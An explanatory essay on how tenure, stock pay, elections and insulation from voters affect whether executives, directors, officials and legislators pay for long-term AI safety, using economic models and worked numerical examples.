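# How tenure and incentives affect the willingness of executives, directors, officials and legislators to pay for long-term AI safety

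## Who decides on AI safety costs, and how long they stay in office

A safety cost is money, delay, lost revenue or lost votes that someone accepts now to reduce the chance or size of later harm from AI. Four groups make most decisions about these costs: executives who run AI companies, directors on those companies' boards, government officials who write and enforce rules, and elected legislators who pass laws. They differ in how long they stay in their posts, how they are rewarded and whom they answer to. Researchers disagree about how far those differences explain which safety costs each group will accept. No published study appears to have put the same AI safety trade-off to all four, so comparisons have to rely on research into each group separately, much of it on subjects other than AI.

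### What one delay costs

Suppose a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI) has a new model ready to sell. Its safety staff have seen signs that the model could help an attacker do serious damage, and ask for three more months of testing. The tests may find nothing, but if they find a flaw, the company can fix it before release.

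The chief executive stands to lose a quarter's revenue from the new product, and some customers may sign with a rival in the meantime. Chief executives of large companies usually receive much of their pay in shares, so they lose money when the share price falls. Median pay for chief executives in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, reached $16.5 million in 2025 filings (Fortune, 2026). *H2 2025 Equilar CEO Tracker* (Chen, 2026) calculates that the 64 chief executives who left large US companies in 2025 had earned an average of $155.9 million each during their tenure. The chief executive could also lose the job. *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (Spencer Stuart, 2026), a yearly count by an executive search firm, links the high turnover of 2025 partly to boards and investors who had lost patience with weak growth and with leaders slow to adapt their companies to AI.

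A director who backs the delay has less money at stake than the chief executive. Directors on S&P 500 boards received an average of $336,352 (Spencer Stuart, 2025), about a fiftieth of the median chief executive's pay. The more likely consequences for a director are a quarrel with the chief executive and a poor result when shareholders next vote on the board.

An official with the legal power to hold the model back loses no revenue by using it, but faces complaints from the company, perhaps a lawsuit, and trouble with superiors if the government wants AI to move fast. A political appointee can lose their job over it. A career official has more protection, although superiors still control postings and bonuses. In the Senior Executive Service, which comprises the top managers in the US civil service, basic pay runs from $151,661 to $228,000, and most performance awards add 5% to 20%, according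 to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senior Executive Service* (2026).

Legislators usually vote on laws that would require every developer to do such testing at its own expense, rather than deciding about a single model. A legislator who supports such a law can lose donations, face opposition from local employers, and lose votes if an opponent can blame the law for lost jobs. The bill can also take months of bargaining, time the legislator could have spent on something voters would notice sooner.

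### Whom each of them answers to

Executives, directors, officials and legislators all decide on AI safety costs at least partly on behalf of someone else. This creates what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) decides for others (the principals) who want something different and cannot fully observe what the agent does.

Directors are agents of the shareholders who elect them, and they supervise the chief executive, who is the board's agent. S&P 500 boards met 7.1 times a year on average, according to Spencer Stuart's 2025 figures. Directors who meet this infrequently will learn that a launch has slipped, but they may struggle to judge whether the extra tests were worth the delay.

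Political appointees answer to the president, who appoints them and can usually remove them. Career officials answer to the appointees above them and, less directly, to Congress and the public. How closely they answer to the president can change even if their posts don't. Congress created the Senior Executive Service in 1978 to provide steady leadership across administrations, and the law reserves roughly 90% of its positions for career staff, who are protected from politically motivated removal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Trump administration has told agencies since January 2025 to reassign senior executives to suit the president's agenda and has encouraged them to open more of these posts to political appointees. An agency can move a senior executive within the same commuting area on 15 days' notice, and refusing the move is grounds for removal.

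A legislator's principals are the voters of a district or state. Party leaders and donors also influence whether the legislator keeps the seat, but the legislator doesn't formally represent them.

Executives, directors, officials and legislators answer to people who tend to see the drawbacks of a safety measure well before its benefits. If safety tests delay a launch, the delay is public the same day, but nobody observes the accident that the tests prevented. A decision-maker who is rewarded for visible results therefore has a reason to skip the tests, even when the people they answer to would want them if fully informed.

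Some of the difficulty would remain even if all decision-makers perfectly served the people they answer to. Shareholders would bear only part of the loss from a serious AI accident. The rest is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-makers. A chief executive who refuses a delay for safety because shareholders would want it refused is serving them faithfully, but the danger to everyone else is unchanged. Legislators represent more of the possible victims than directors do, but they do not represent people in other countries, and future generations have no vote.

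### Term, tenure and time horizon

People who complain about short-term thinking often confuse terms, tenure and time horizons. A term is the fixed period after which an officeholder must be re-elected or reappointed to stay in office. Tenure is the time a person actually spends in a post, which may cover many terms. A time horizon is how far ahead consequences still affect a person's decision.

Members of the US House of Representatives serve two-year terms, but the average member had already served 8.6 years when the current Congress opened in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Careers* (2025). Political appointees face no election and usually have no fixed term, but they often leave within a few years.

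How far ahead people plan does not follow from how long they have served or how long they expect to stay. A House member with twenty years' service may think no further than the next primary, because keeping the seat depends on winning it. An executive who will retire next year may look a decade ahead if most of the family's wealth will stay in the company's shares. The usual argument is that people who expect a short tenure plan less far ahead. *Quick exits*, from the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal government, argues that appointees who expect a short stay have little reason to take on problems where results come slowly, and drift towards quick, visible wins. The Partnership's *Quiet Chaos* makes a similar case that acting officials, who fill vacant posts temporarily, tend to put off long-range planning. Both pieces count departures in detail but do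 not measure what the officials did with their time, so the link between tenure and planning horizon is inferred.

PwC (2025), reporting on a survey of 4,701 chief executives, lists the mismatch between their short expected tenure and long-term forces such as AI and climate change among the barriers to changing a company. In that survey, 42% thought their company would remain viable for less than ten years on its current path. Many executives evidently see a threat that lies near or beyond the end of their own likely tenure.

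The table gives the latest figures for each office. For career officials, the closest recent official figure is for all federal employees, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Tenure in 2026* (2026). The data on political appointees are old, covering 1981 to 1991, and come from *Political Appointees*, a study by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Figures for departing directors come from Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026).

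| Office | Term | Tenure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-company chief executive | Usually none; the board can dismiss | 7.6 years so far; 8.5 years at departure | Mean for sitting S&P 500 chief executives, 2025 (Spencer Stuart); mean for those who left S&P 1500 companies in 2025 (Spencer Stuart) |
| Independent director | Usually one year, sometimes three | 7.8 years so far; 11.3 years at departure | Mean for sitting S&P 500 directors, 2025 (Spencer Stuart); mean for leavers, 2026 (Spencer Stuart) |
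| Senate-confirmed political appointee | Usually none; the president can dismiss | 2.1 years | Median for posts without a fixed term, 1981–1991 (GAO) |
| Career official | None | 7.0 years so far | Median time with the employer, all federal staff, January 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) |
| US House member | Two years | 8.6 years so far | Mean earlier service in the House, January 2025 (Congressional Research Service) |
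| US senator | Six years | 11.2 years so far | Mean earlier service in the Senate, January 2025 (Congressional Research Service) |

Figures marked "so far" count time served by people still in post. For a decision about future harm, the time they have left matters more. Where people arrive and leave at a steady rate over many years, the average time served so far equals the average time still to come. Tenure among chief executives, directors and members of Congress has been stable enough in recent years for this to work as a rough guide, so a sitting House member might expect to serve another eight or nine years on average. This guide doesn't work for political appointees, most of whom leave when the president does.

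The average tenure of departing chief executives depends heavily on who leaves in a given period. O'Kelley and Combe, in *Global CEO Turnover Index*, put the mean at large companies worldwide at 9.0 years in the first half of 2026, up from 6.6 a year earlier. Brady (2026) reported 11.8 years for those who left in the first quarter. The half-year figure covers only 101 departures, so a few very long tenures can move it. Medians are lower, and Chen found one of 6.2 years for 2025, against a mean of 7.7. PwC's *Today's CEOs* reports that the S&P 500 average has stayed at roughly 7.5 years over the past decade. Individual tenures vary widely, and 45% of the S&P 500 chief executives who left in 2025 did so within five years of taking the job. Technology chief executives who left that year had served 11.3 years on average, the longest of any sector in Spencer Stuart's count, and a founder with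 voting control can stay longer.

The Partnership for Public Service found that 27 Senate-confirmed officials left the Cabinet departments in the first 18 months of the second Trump administration, after eight months on average. That average needs careful reading because it covers only the officials who left, none of whom could have served more than 18 months, and almost nine in ten of their colleagues were still in post. Among appointees who do not need Senate approval, 24.6% had left. McKinsey's *For new federal cabinet nominees, so much to do* reports that, from Reagan to Trump, cabinet members confirmed in a president's first term served under four years on average. Regulators with fixed terms are a partial exception, since GAO noted that they generally stayed longer than other appointees.

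The figure for career officials probably understates how long the senior ones remain in government. In 1998 about 30% of career members of the Senior Executive Service had between 25 and 29 years of federal service, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Senior Executive Service*. But that is total time in government, during which an official may hold many posts. The congressional figures are more exact, though they predate the midterm elections of November 2026. The averages also don't show that long service is more common in the Senate, where 45% of members had served more than 12 years in that chamber, compared with about 23% in the House.

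Even with these cautions, average tenures in business and Congress are broadly similar. Chief executives, directors and House members have all served for around eight years on average, and senators for longer. Political appointees are the exception, with shorter tenures. If executives and legislators differ in their willingness to accept safety costs, time in office is unlikely to be the main reason. The difference is more likely to come from pay, from accountability (the power of others to remove, reward or punish a decision-maker for results), or from who bears the cost.

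### A rule for the decision

A simple rule keeps these influences apart. A person accepts a safety cost if

**s × A × L × D × [p + (1 − p) × r] > k**

In the case of the delayed model, the letters mean the following.

- k is the personal cost now: the lost bonus, the lost votes, the quarrel with a superior, and any risk of losing the post for having agreed to the delay.
- A is the cut in the chance of harm that three months of testing would bring.
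- L is the total loss if the harm happens, in the same units as k.
- s is the share of that loss the person would feel, whether through money, reputation, injury or concern for others.
- D is the discount factor. Discounting means giving a later gain or loss less weight than the same gain or loss today, so D is 1 for someone who treats the two alike and falls towards 0 for someone who cares only about the present.
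- p is the chance that the person will still be in post when the harm comes.
- r is the part of their share that they would still feel after leaving, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it.

Multiplying s, A and L gives the loss a person could expect to avoid if the harm were immediate. D reduces that figure to account for delay. The bracket adjusts for the chance that the person has left by the time the harm occurs. With probability p they are still in post and feel the full share, and with probability 1 − p they have left and feel only a fraction r of it.

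The bracket can also be written as r + (1 − r) × p, which makes the role of tenure easier to see. If r is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever p is, so tenure makes no difference. If r is 0, the bracket equals p, and a person certain to have left office has no reason of their own to pay anything. For values of r in between, the bracket ranges from r to 1, so longer tenure can multiply the left side by at most 1/r. If half the loss would follow a person out of office, for example, longer tenure can at most double the weight they give to it. A catastrophe bad enough to reach everyone would also harm people who had left office, which raises r.

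D and p are easy to confuse because both shrink as the harm moves further into the future, but they call for different remedies. A longer contract will not help an impatient executive who is already sure to stay, because the problem is a low D. If a patient executive is about to leave, p is low, and keeping part of their pay at risk after departure could help by raising r.

The rule is a simplification, because boards and legislatures decide by vote, nobody knows A or L with any precision for advanced AI, and some people will accept a cost out of duty without weighing it. It still helps locate disagreements, because the main positions on who will pay for AI safety differ over which factor is decisive.

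One position is that short tenure and pay in shares lead executives to put safety off. This argument depends mainly on p and r, because an executive who has left and sold their shares before the harm arrives is little affected by it. Pay in shares also raises k, since a delay for safety can lower the share price at once.

Critics of electoral politics attribute the problem to k and D. Votes lost at the next election make k large, and a legislator who must win that election gives little weight to anything after it. These critics expect better from officials with insulation, meaning rules that protect a decision-maker from removal or pressure by voters, shareholders or superiors. Insulation lowers k, and a secure post raises p.

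Those who think elected legislators are more willing to pay expect k to be small for them, because a testing law puts the expense on companies, and k can even be negative if voters want the law. They add that s is larger for a legislator than for an executive, because the people who would suffer the harm can vote.

People who think competition matters more than anyone's time horizon see A and k as the decisive factors. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, one company's delay barely lowers the chance of harm, so A is very small, and the company loses customers to the rival, which raises k. Because the rule multiplies its factors, a very small A keeps the left side small even for an executive who is certain to stay for decades. A testing law that binds all the rivals would raise A and remove most of the lost customers from k, without changing how long anyone stays in office.

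## The view that short tenure and stock pay make executives put off safety

People who blame short tenure and stock pay for weak safety spending point out that executives may leave or sell their shares before prevention pays off. Since the 1980s, economists have built models in which managers cut spending that would have paid for itself, even when both they and their investors are sensible.

### Why rational investors don't prevent the cuts

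Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers who care about the share price may behave short-sightedly even though investors are not fooled. He was answering economists such as Michael Jensen, who held that such managers will look after the long run because nobody can systematically fool investors.

Investors in Stein's model cannot observe a company's true value, only its earnings, which mix lasting strength with passing luck. When earnings beat expectations, investors treat part of the surprise as lasting and bid up the shares. The manager knows this and can raise this year's earnings by skipping useful spending that outsiders cannot distinguish from ordinary running costs. Stein's examples include extra attention to clients and low prices that attract future customers. Skipping a new factory is harder because investors would notice.

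Managers at an AI company could probably cut safety testing without outsiders noticing. Much of the testing is done by engineers who also do other work, and outsiders rarely know how many weeks of it a product needed. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* lists studies that link pressure to meet earnings targets with worse workplace safety, so managers do seem to cut safety under that pressure.

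Investors understand the temptation, so they assume that hidden cuts produced some of this year's earnings and discount the figure. A manager who restores the spending then reports lower earnings than investors expected, and investors who cannot see the reason conclude that the business has weakened. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Managers and investors would both prefer no cuts and no suspicion, but if investors stopped suspecting cuts, any single manager could gain by making them.

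### A worked example with safety testing

Suppose an AI developer earns $100 million a year before any hidden cuts and, as Stein assumes, pays it all out to shareholders. Investors require a 10% return, so the company is worth $1 billion. They treat 20 cents of each unexpected dollar of earnings as lasting. The chief executive owns 1% of the company and sells a quarter of that stake after the company pays this year's dividend.

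Skipping the first dollar of safety testing costs the company $1.10 next year in repairs and lost customers, so at a 10% return the company breaks even. The chief executive cuts the least useful tests first, so each further $1 million of cuts raises the cost of skipping another dollar of testing by 11 cents.

If investors expect no cuts, a $1 million cut brings the chief executive $10,000 in extra dividends. Investors also permanently raise their forecast by $200,000 a year, which adds $2 million to the company's value and $5,000 to the price of the quarter of their shares that the chief executive sells. The chief executive therefore gains $15,000. The cut costs the company about $1.16 million next year, and the chief executive's share of that cost, through the three quarters of their shares that they keep, is about $7,900 in today's money.

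It pays to go on cutting until the last dollar costs as much as it brings in. Stein's condition for that point is

**c′(b) = [(1 + i) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / i]**

where

- b is the size of the hidden cut, and c′(b) is what the last dollar of it costs the company next year;
- i is the return investors require, here 0.10;
- π is the fraction of their shares the manager sells, here 0.25;
- α is the fraction of an earnings surprise that investors treat as lasting, here 0.20.

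The right-hand side equals 2.20. The cost of the last dollar cut rises from $1.10 to $2.20 as the cut grows to $10 million, and a cut of that size costs the company $16.5 million the following year.

Once cutting the tests has become routine, the company gains $10 million each year from the current cut and pays $16.5 million for the previous one, so it reports $93.5 million instead of $100 million. Investors know roughly what is going on and correctly value the company at $935 million, but shareholders are still $65 million worse off than if nobody had ever cut the tests.

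Now suppose the chief executive restores the full testing budget. The company still has to pay for last year's cut, so earnings are $83.5 million. Investors see a $10 million shortfall, lower their forecast by $2 million a year, and take $20 million off the company's value. The chief executive loses $100,000 in dividends and $50,000 on the shares sold. Next year's savings return about $112,500 in today's money on the shares they kept, so restoring the budget leaves them $37,500 poorer, even though the company would have gained $5 million. Explaining the shortfall to investors would not help much, because they cannot check the explanation and any manager with weak results could offer the same one.

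The size of the wasteful cuts depends heavily on the fraction π. A chief executive who sold half their shares instead of a quarter would cut $30 million, three times as much, and one who sold none and ignored the current price would make no wasteful cuts. Stein lets π stand for anything that makes today's price matter, including a possible takeover or a need to issue new shares. The model is therefore more about how long managers keep their shares than about their tenure.

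The example also assumes conditions that favor safety. The cost of the skipped tests is certain to arrive after one year, and the company pays all of it. If the cost came after fifteen years, or fell mostly on people outside the company, the chief executive would cut more testing.

### Careers and the final years in office

Managers care about their next job as well as their shares. Narayanan (1985) modelled a manager who knows more than shareholders about the firm's decisions. Such a manager may choose quick profits over a slower project that would serve shareholders better, because quick profits build the manager's reputation sooner, which brings higher wages sooner. In the model, this temptation is weaker for managers with more experience or longer contracts, and in riskier firms.

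Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) is less pessimistic. It finds that career motives can help or harm a company, depending on how closely the manager's reputational interests match the company's financial interests. Executives have a career reason to test thoroughly if future employers value a clean safety record, but a reason to test less if those employers mainly notice successful launches.

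A review by David Hirshleifer describes how managers who are building a reputation try to bring good news forward and delay bad news. This puts safety tests before launch at a particular disadvantage, because their most useful result is bad news, and the people who will judge the manager hear it early.

Marinovic and Varas (2019), in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, expect short-termism to grow as a chief executive nears departure, whereas Narayanan expects it to be worst among inexperienced managers. In their model, the chief executive can raise results by working harder or by manipulation, which raises current results but damages the company later. Pay tied to results in, say, year six encourages effort that year and discourages earlier manipulation that would hurt year-six results, but it also tempts the chief executive to manipulate results in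 year six. Early in a tenure, the company can offset that temptation by also tying pay to results in later years. Manipulation increases near the end because few later years remain.

Marinovic and Varas find that tying a chief executive's wealth to the company long after retirement is expensive and only partly solves this problem. Retired executives can no longer influence results through effort, but they still bear the risk of a falling share price and want compensation for it. Even the contract that is best for shareholders therefore generally leaves some manipulation in place. For AI safety, this means a board could design pay competently, in shareholders' interests, and still end up with a chief executive who skimps on testing in their last few years in the job.

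Economists disagree about how far better pay contracts could reduce short-termism. In *Dynamic CEO Compensation*, Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues propose holding a chief executive's pay in an account of cash and company shares that pays out gradually, with the timing chosen to deter short-termism. In *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment*, Laux (2011) shows that a long vesting period can backfire when the board may replace the chief executive before it ends. If dismissed executives forfeit options that have not yet vested (become their own), a longer vesting period gives them more to lose from one bad year, and so more reason to avoid one at the company's later expense. This risk matters in practice because many chief executives leave within five years.

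### Short postings and rare disasters

John Downer, who studies technology and society at the University of Bristol, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that organisations work to timescales poorly suited to preventing accidents so rare that most managers never see one. Managers hold a post for a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing such an accident, however terrible it would be.

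An example with invented numbers shows how hard it is to tell a careful manager from a careless one by their record. If good prevention keeps the chance of disaster at 1 in 200 each year and skimping doubles it to 1 in 100, a careful manager has a 97.5% chance of a clean record over five years, and a careless one has a 95.1% chance. The board will almost always see a clean record and learn almost nothing from it. Even if the company held back all of the manager's pay and cancelled it after a disaster, a careless manager would lose on average only about 4.9% of that pay, compared with 2.5% for a careful one. Longer tenure helps only modestly, since the chances of a clean record over twenty years are still about 90% and 82%.

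Aircraft makers maintained expensive safety practices for decades under managers who answered to shareholders. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, an essay written after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, Downer attributes the industry's safety to practices such as studying every failure and near miss, and choosing familiar designs over promising new ones. Executives had to put these practices ahead of shorter-term gains and defend them without firm numbers. When a company lets them slip, the effects appear slowly. Downer suspects that Boeing let them slip, but warns against reading too much into one incident. Short tenure therefore doesn't rule out good prevention. But the aircraft industry learned from a long series of crashes and kept its designs stable, which AI developers can't easily do because they replace their models every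 few months.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies Downer's argument to frontier AI and proposes that the law should require developers to insure against catastrophes. An insurer that thinks a developer is careless can raise its premium this year, long before any disaster, so the company pays more while the responsible manager is still in the job. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, acknowledges that insurers face short-term pressure too. An underwriter (the employee who decides which risks to cover) may write risky policies and leave the losses to a successor. Trout also notes that managers who resist safety spending are not necessarily spending too little, since some of it may not be worth the money.

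### What share prices can and cannot correct

Many economists would object that the stock market already solves the problem. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that even a shareholder who plans to sell soon gains from a good long-term investment, because the share price rises when investors learn of it, before the profits arrive. By the same logic, if skipping tests makes a costly accident more likely, the price should fall right away, and a chief executive who sells that day should get less for the shares.

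This works only for cuts that investors can see, and Stein's model is about cuts they can't see. The evidence from visible investment is also weaker than it looks. Stein discusses a study by John McConnell and Chris Muscarella, which found that share prices generally rose when companies announced more investment. Jensen took this as a sign that managers had no reason to invest too little, but Stein points out that if managers rejected all but the very best projects, share prices would rise even more when they announced one.

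Share prices also leave out harm that the company will never pay for. Suppose that skipping tests adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would do $50 billion of damage, of which the company would pay $2 billion. Fully informed investors would take $20 million off the company's value, although the added expected harm to everyone is $500 million. Limited liability, which caps what shareholders can lose, can widen that gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that the threat to a company's reputation might encourage investment in safety more strongly than short-term competition suggests. It also said that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, so the size of either effect is a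 guess.

Rahmandad, Henderson and Repenning ask in *Making the Numbers?* why companies do not fail more often if their managers are so short-sighted. On Stein's account, short-sighted companies need not fail. The company in the worked example loses 6.5% of its earnings every year and stays in business. A company that neglects the risk of a rare disaster can look healthy for decades.

### Founders and their need for capital

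The short-tenure explanation is weakest for founders. A founder with voting control may run a company for decades and never sell most of the shares. Investors in young technology companies also tend to care little about current profits, because this year's earnings are a poor guide to the value of a product that does not exist yet. In Stein's model, that means a low α. With α at zero, the hidden cut in the worked example shrinks from $10 million to about $3.3 million.

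But a founder who never sells a share may still need a high share price, because building frontier models takes enormous sums and the company may have to raise money again next year. If new investors put $10 billion into a company valued at $90 billion before the investment, they receive 10% of it. At a valuation of $70 billion they receive 12.5%, so the founder's stake shrinks more. Staff who are paid partly in shares add to the pressure, since they may leave for a rival if the price stalls. Investors who ignore profits may still watch revenue growth or launch dates, and a founder can improve both by shortening tests.

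Stein's reasoning suggests that Google and Meta face a different mix of pressures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta can fund AI from advertising profits, which lowers π, but investors watch a mature business's earnings closely, which raises α, and the company may divert research money to support its quarterly earnings. Stein cites the chip maker Analog Devices, which invested in young technology firms whose losses did not appear in its own earnings. After an accounting change in 1985 brought those losses into its results, its new investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research spending kept growing. The timing is consistent with Stein's reasoning, though a single company is weak evidence.

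If a long-serving founder is impatient because the company needs capital, a longer tenure will not make the founder more patient. Cash reserves would help more, as would investors who can see how much testing the company does.

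## The view that elections shorten horizons and insulated officials do better

Critics of electoral politics think legislators have even less reason than executives to pay for long-term safety. A chief executive who keeps company shares will eventually bear part of the cost of skipped tests, but a legislator who loses the next election gains little from preventing a disaster ten years later. These critics would leave decisions about paying for safety to officials whose jobs don't depend on voters.

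### Policy before an election

Economists first made this argument about jobs and prices. Johan Åkerman showed in 1947 that short-term economic cycles in the United States had followed the four-year presidential calendar between 1830 and 1945. Dubois notes in *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus* that Åkerman offered no precise mechanism for this pattern.

In 1975, William Nordhaus modelled how elections can shorten a government's horizon. Voters in his model judge a government mainly by the recent economy. Extra government spending or lower interest rates can reduce unemployment quickly, while the resulting inflation arrives later, so the government stimulates the economy before an election and lets unemployment rise afterwards. In the long run, the model predicts more inflation and less unemployment than would be best, according to Mises Wire's *The Political Business Cycle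 50 Years Later* (2025). Nordhaus's data from nine countries fitted the theory well in the United States but gave mixed results elsewhere. Nordhaus (1989) traced such theories to the obvious facts that voters care about the economy and politicians care about power.

Suppose voters give each year half the weight of the year after it. In a four-year term, the last year counts for 53% of their verdict and the first for only 7%, so a politician who has to impose the cost of a safety measure would do it soon after an election. In a two-year term, like a US House member's, the first year counts for 33%, so no time carries a comparably low political risk. The arrival of dangerous AI models is also unlikely to follow the election cycle.

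Rogoff (1990), in *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles*, reached a similar result for government budgets without assuming that voters are forgetful. In the model, voters reason well but lack information. More competent leaders can provide more services from the same taxes. Voters notice taxes and everyday services at once, but they learn about public investment only later. Before an election, a competent leader therefore shifts more money from investment to visible benefits than a less competent leader could afford to. Voters judge the leader's competence correctly, but the country loses useful investment.

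Investments such as a government laboratory that tests AI models would lose funding before an election. If a legislature moves $100 million from the laboratory to tax rebates, voters receive the rebates before they vote and may never hear about the tests that were not run. Electing more able politicians would not help, because in Rogoff's model they are the ones who distort the budget.

### Why preventing a disaster wins few votes

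Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. A legislator who lets it go ahead has a 95% chance of looking right, and voters will enjoy the product. If the legislator votes to halt it instead, voters visibly lose those benefits and may never find out whether the halt was necessary.

In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Maskin and Tirole model how voters' ignorance affects elected officials. An official chooses between two policies twice, each time knowing which is better for voters. Voters know only that one policy, the popular one, is more likely to be right. Some officials want what voters would want if fully informed, and others want the opposite. A politician faces an election between the two decisions, while a "judge", meaning here any official whose tenure doesn't depend on their decisions, stays for both.

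If voters get no evidence before the election about whether a decision was right, a politician who cares more about staying in office than about that decision will choose the popular policy even when it is wrong. Maskin and Tirole call this pandering. Suppose the popular policy is right 60% of the time and 80% of officials share the voters' interests. Out of two decisions, an insulated judge gets 1.6 right on average, a pandering politician 1.4, and a referendum 1.2. If the two percentages are swapped, the referendum gets 1.6 right and the judge 1.2. Insulation therefore helps only if officials are more likely to share the public's interests than the public is to know the right answer.

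Elections work better when voters learn the truth in time. Let w be the value a politician places on staying in office, relative to choosing the policy they prefer now, and let f be the chance that voters learn before the election whether the decision was right. Politicians of every kind may pander if

**w × (1 − 2f) ≥ 1**

If w is 2, this can happen only when f is 25% or less. When f is above 50%, even politicians who don't share the voters' interests choose the right policy, because voters would probably catch them if they didn't.

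This condition assumes that voters are equally likely to learn the truth after either decision. But an accident can expose a mistaken release of an AI model, whereas a correct halt leaves no such evidence. If voters can learn the truth only after a release, the condition becomes w × (1 − f) ≥ 1, and pandering remains possible until f reaches 50%. All of this assumes that voters favor release; if they favor a halt, pandering politicians will halt the model.

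### Promises that governments are tempted to break

Even a government with no election to win can struggle to keep a promise about safety. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a far-sighted government with the right goals can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a rule. Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan that is best today stops being best once people have acted on their expectations. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. People know that it will protect any houses already there, so they build, and the government then has to pay for dams.

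Monetary policy is the best-known case. In a simple version of their model, unemployment depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected:

**u = n − h × (x − e)**

Here u is unemployment, n is its normal rate, x is inflation, e is the inflation people expected, and h is how many points unemployment falls for each point of unexpected inflation. Suppose n is 5% and h is 0.5. If people believe a promise of zero inflation, the government can cut unemployment to 3% by allowing 4% inflation, and may think that worthwhile. But people foresee this and expect 4%. Keeping the promise would then raise unemployment to 7%, so the government allows 4% inflation and unemployment stays at 5%.

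Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules that are hard to change, such as laws that take effect only after two years. In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff instead proposed an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, as Alesina and Tabellini recount in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007). Such a banker has little desire to break a promise of low inflation, and so keeps it.

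A government would be similarly tempted to break a promise to halt dangerous AI models. Suppose it says it will halt any model that fails a safety test, and a halt would cost the developer $5 billion. For $1 billion, the developer can adopt a safer design that lowers the chance of failing from 40% to 10%. If the developer is sure the government will keep its word, the safer design saves $1.5 billion on average and is worth buying. If the developer thinks there is only a 50% chance that the government will keep its word, the average saving falls to $750 million, which is less than the design costs, so the developer won't buy it.

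Suppose also that releasing a model brings total benefits of $20 billion, but releasing one that failed the test also brings expected harm of $18 billion. Once a model has failed, releasing it looks $2 billion better than halting it. A government that decides case by case will release it, and developers who expect this will skip the safer design. Each model is then worth $12.8 billion on average. If the government always kept its promise to halt failed models, the average would be $17 billion, even after paying for the safer design and halting one model in ten.

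Protecting officials from voters would not solve this problem alone. An official who weighed benefits and harms exactly as the public does would still release the model that failed the test. The official would also need a legal duty to apply the test, or a stronger dislike of AI risk than the public has. Such an official would sometimes block a model that would have done more good than harm.

### Which decisions suit politicians and which suit officials

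Alesina and Tabellini assume that politicians and senior officials respond to different rewards. Politicians want results good enough to win re-election and gain nothing from doing better, while officials want to look as able as possible to professional peers and future employers.

Results in their model depend on effort, ability and luck. When people's ability at a task varies widely, good results are stronger evidence of ability, so an official has more reason to work hard. A politician has less reason, because effort is less likely to decide whether the results are good enough. With a variance of 1 for both ability and luck, the reward for a little extra effort is 0.50 for the official and 0.28 for the politician. With a variance of 4 for ability, the rewards are 0.80 and 0.18. The comparison also depends on how much the official values reputation and the politician values the post, which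 this version of the model sets equal.

Luck weakens both incentives. If the variance of luck rises to 4 while the variance of ability stays at 1, the rewards fall to 0.20 for the official and 0.18 for the politician. Luck matters for AI safety because it largely determines the record of anyone guarding against rare disasters. Alesina and Tabellini expect peers to judge technical work better than voters can, which would help the official. Peers could, for example, check how well the official ran the tests instead of waiting for an accident.

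Maskin and Tirole add that a judge has more reason than a politician to investigate before deciding, because a politician who may lose office by acting on the findings gains less from them. Suppose an inquiry takes half the maximum effort a judge would put into it. A politician who shares the voters' interests will undertake it only if they value staying in office less than half as much as getting this decision right.

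The second part of *Bureaucrats or politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2008) extended the comparison to officeholders with several tasks. The table compares AI safety with the main conditions in these models.

| Feature of the decision | Who is better suited | Does AI safety fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Voters know little about the right choice (Maskin and Tirole) | Officials | Yes, where judging a model takes technical knowledge |
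| Results come to light slowly (Maskin and Tirole) | Officials | Yes for rare or distant harm, less so for common accidents |
| Interest groups have large stakes (Alesina and Tabellini) | Officials | Yes, although companies may also win over their regulators |
| Governments are tempted to break promises (Alesina and Tabellini) | Officials | Yes, if developers plan around the likely response |
| The decision is exceptionally important (Maskin and Tirole) | Politicians | Yes for the most dangerous models |
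| The public's goals may change (Alesina and Tabellini) | Politicians | Probably, as people learn what AI can do |
| Losers need compensation (Alesina and Tabellini) | Politicians | Yes, if safety rules cost jobs or investment |

The condition about importance counts against giving the most important decisions to insulated officials. Maskin and Tirole reason that politicians want to be remembered for great decisions, so they pander less when the stakes are high. Voters can then learn something from the decision and remove officials who seem to have the wrong aims. In the earlier example, a politician who doesn't pander gets 1.63 decisions right, slightly more than the judge's 1.6. But the whole advantage comes from the second decision, which may come too late if the first was catastrophic. The desire to be remembered may also be a weak reason to prevent disasters, since politicians may get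 little credit for a disaster that never happened.

### Stating and measuring the goal

Anyone can check whether central bankers have met their target. In Britain, politicians choose the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. An AI safety regulator has no target that is as easy to check. A legislature could ask it to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below one in a thousand, but years without a disaster would be weak evidence that the regulator had succeeded.

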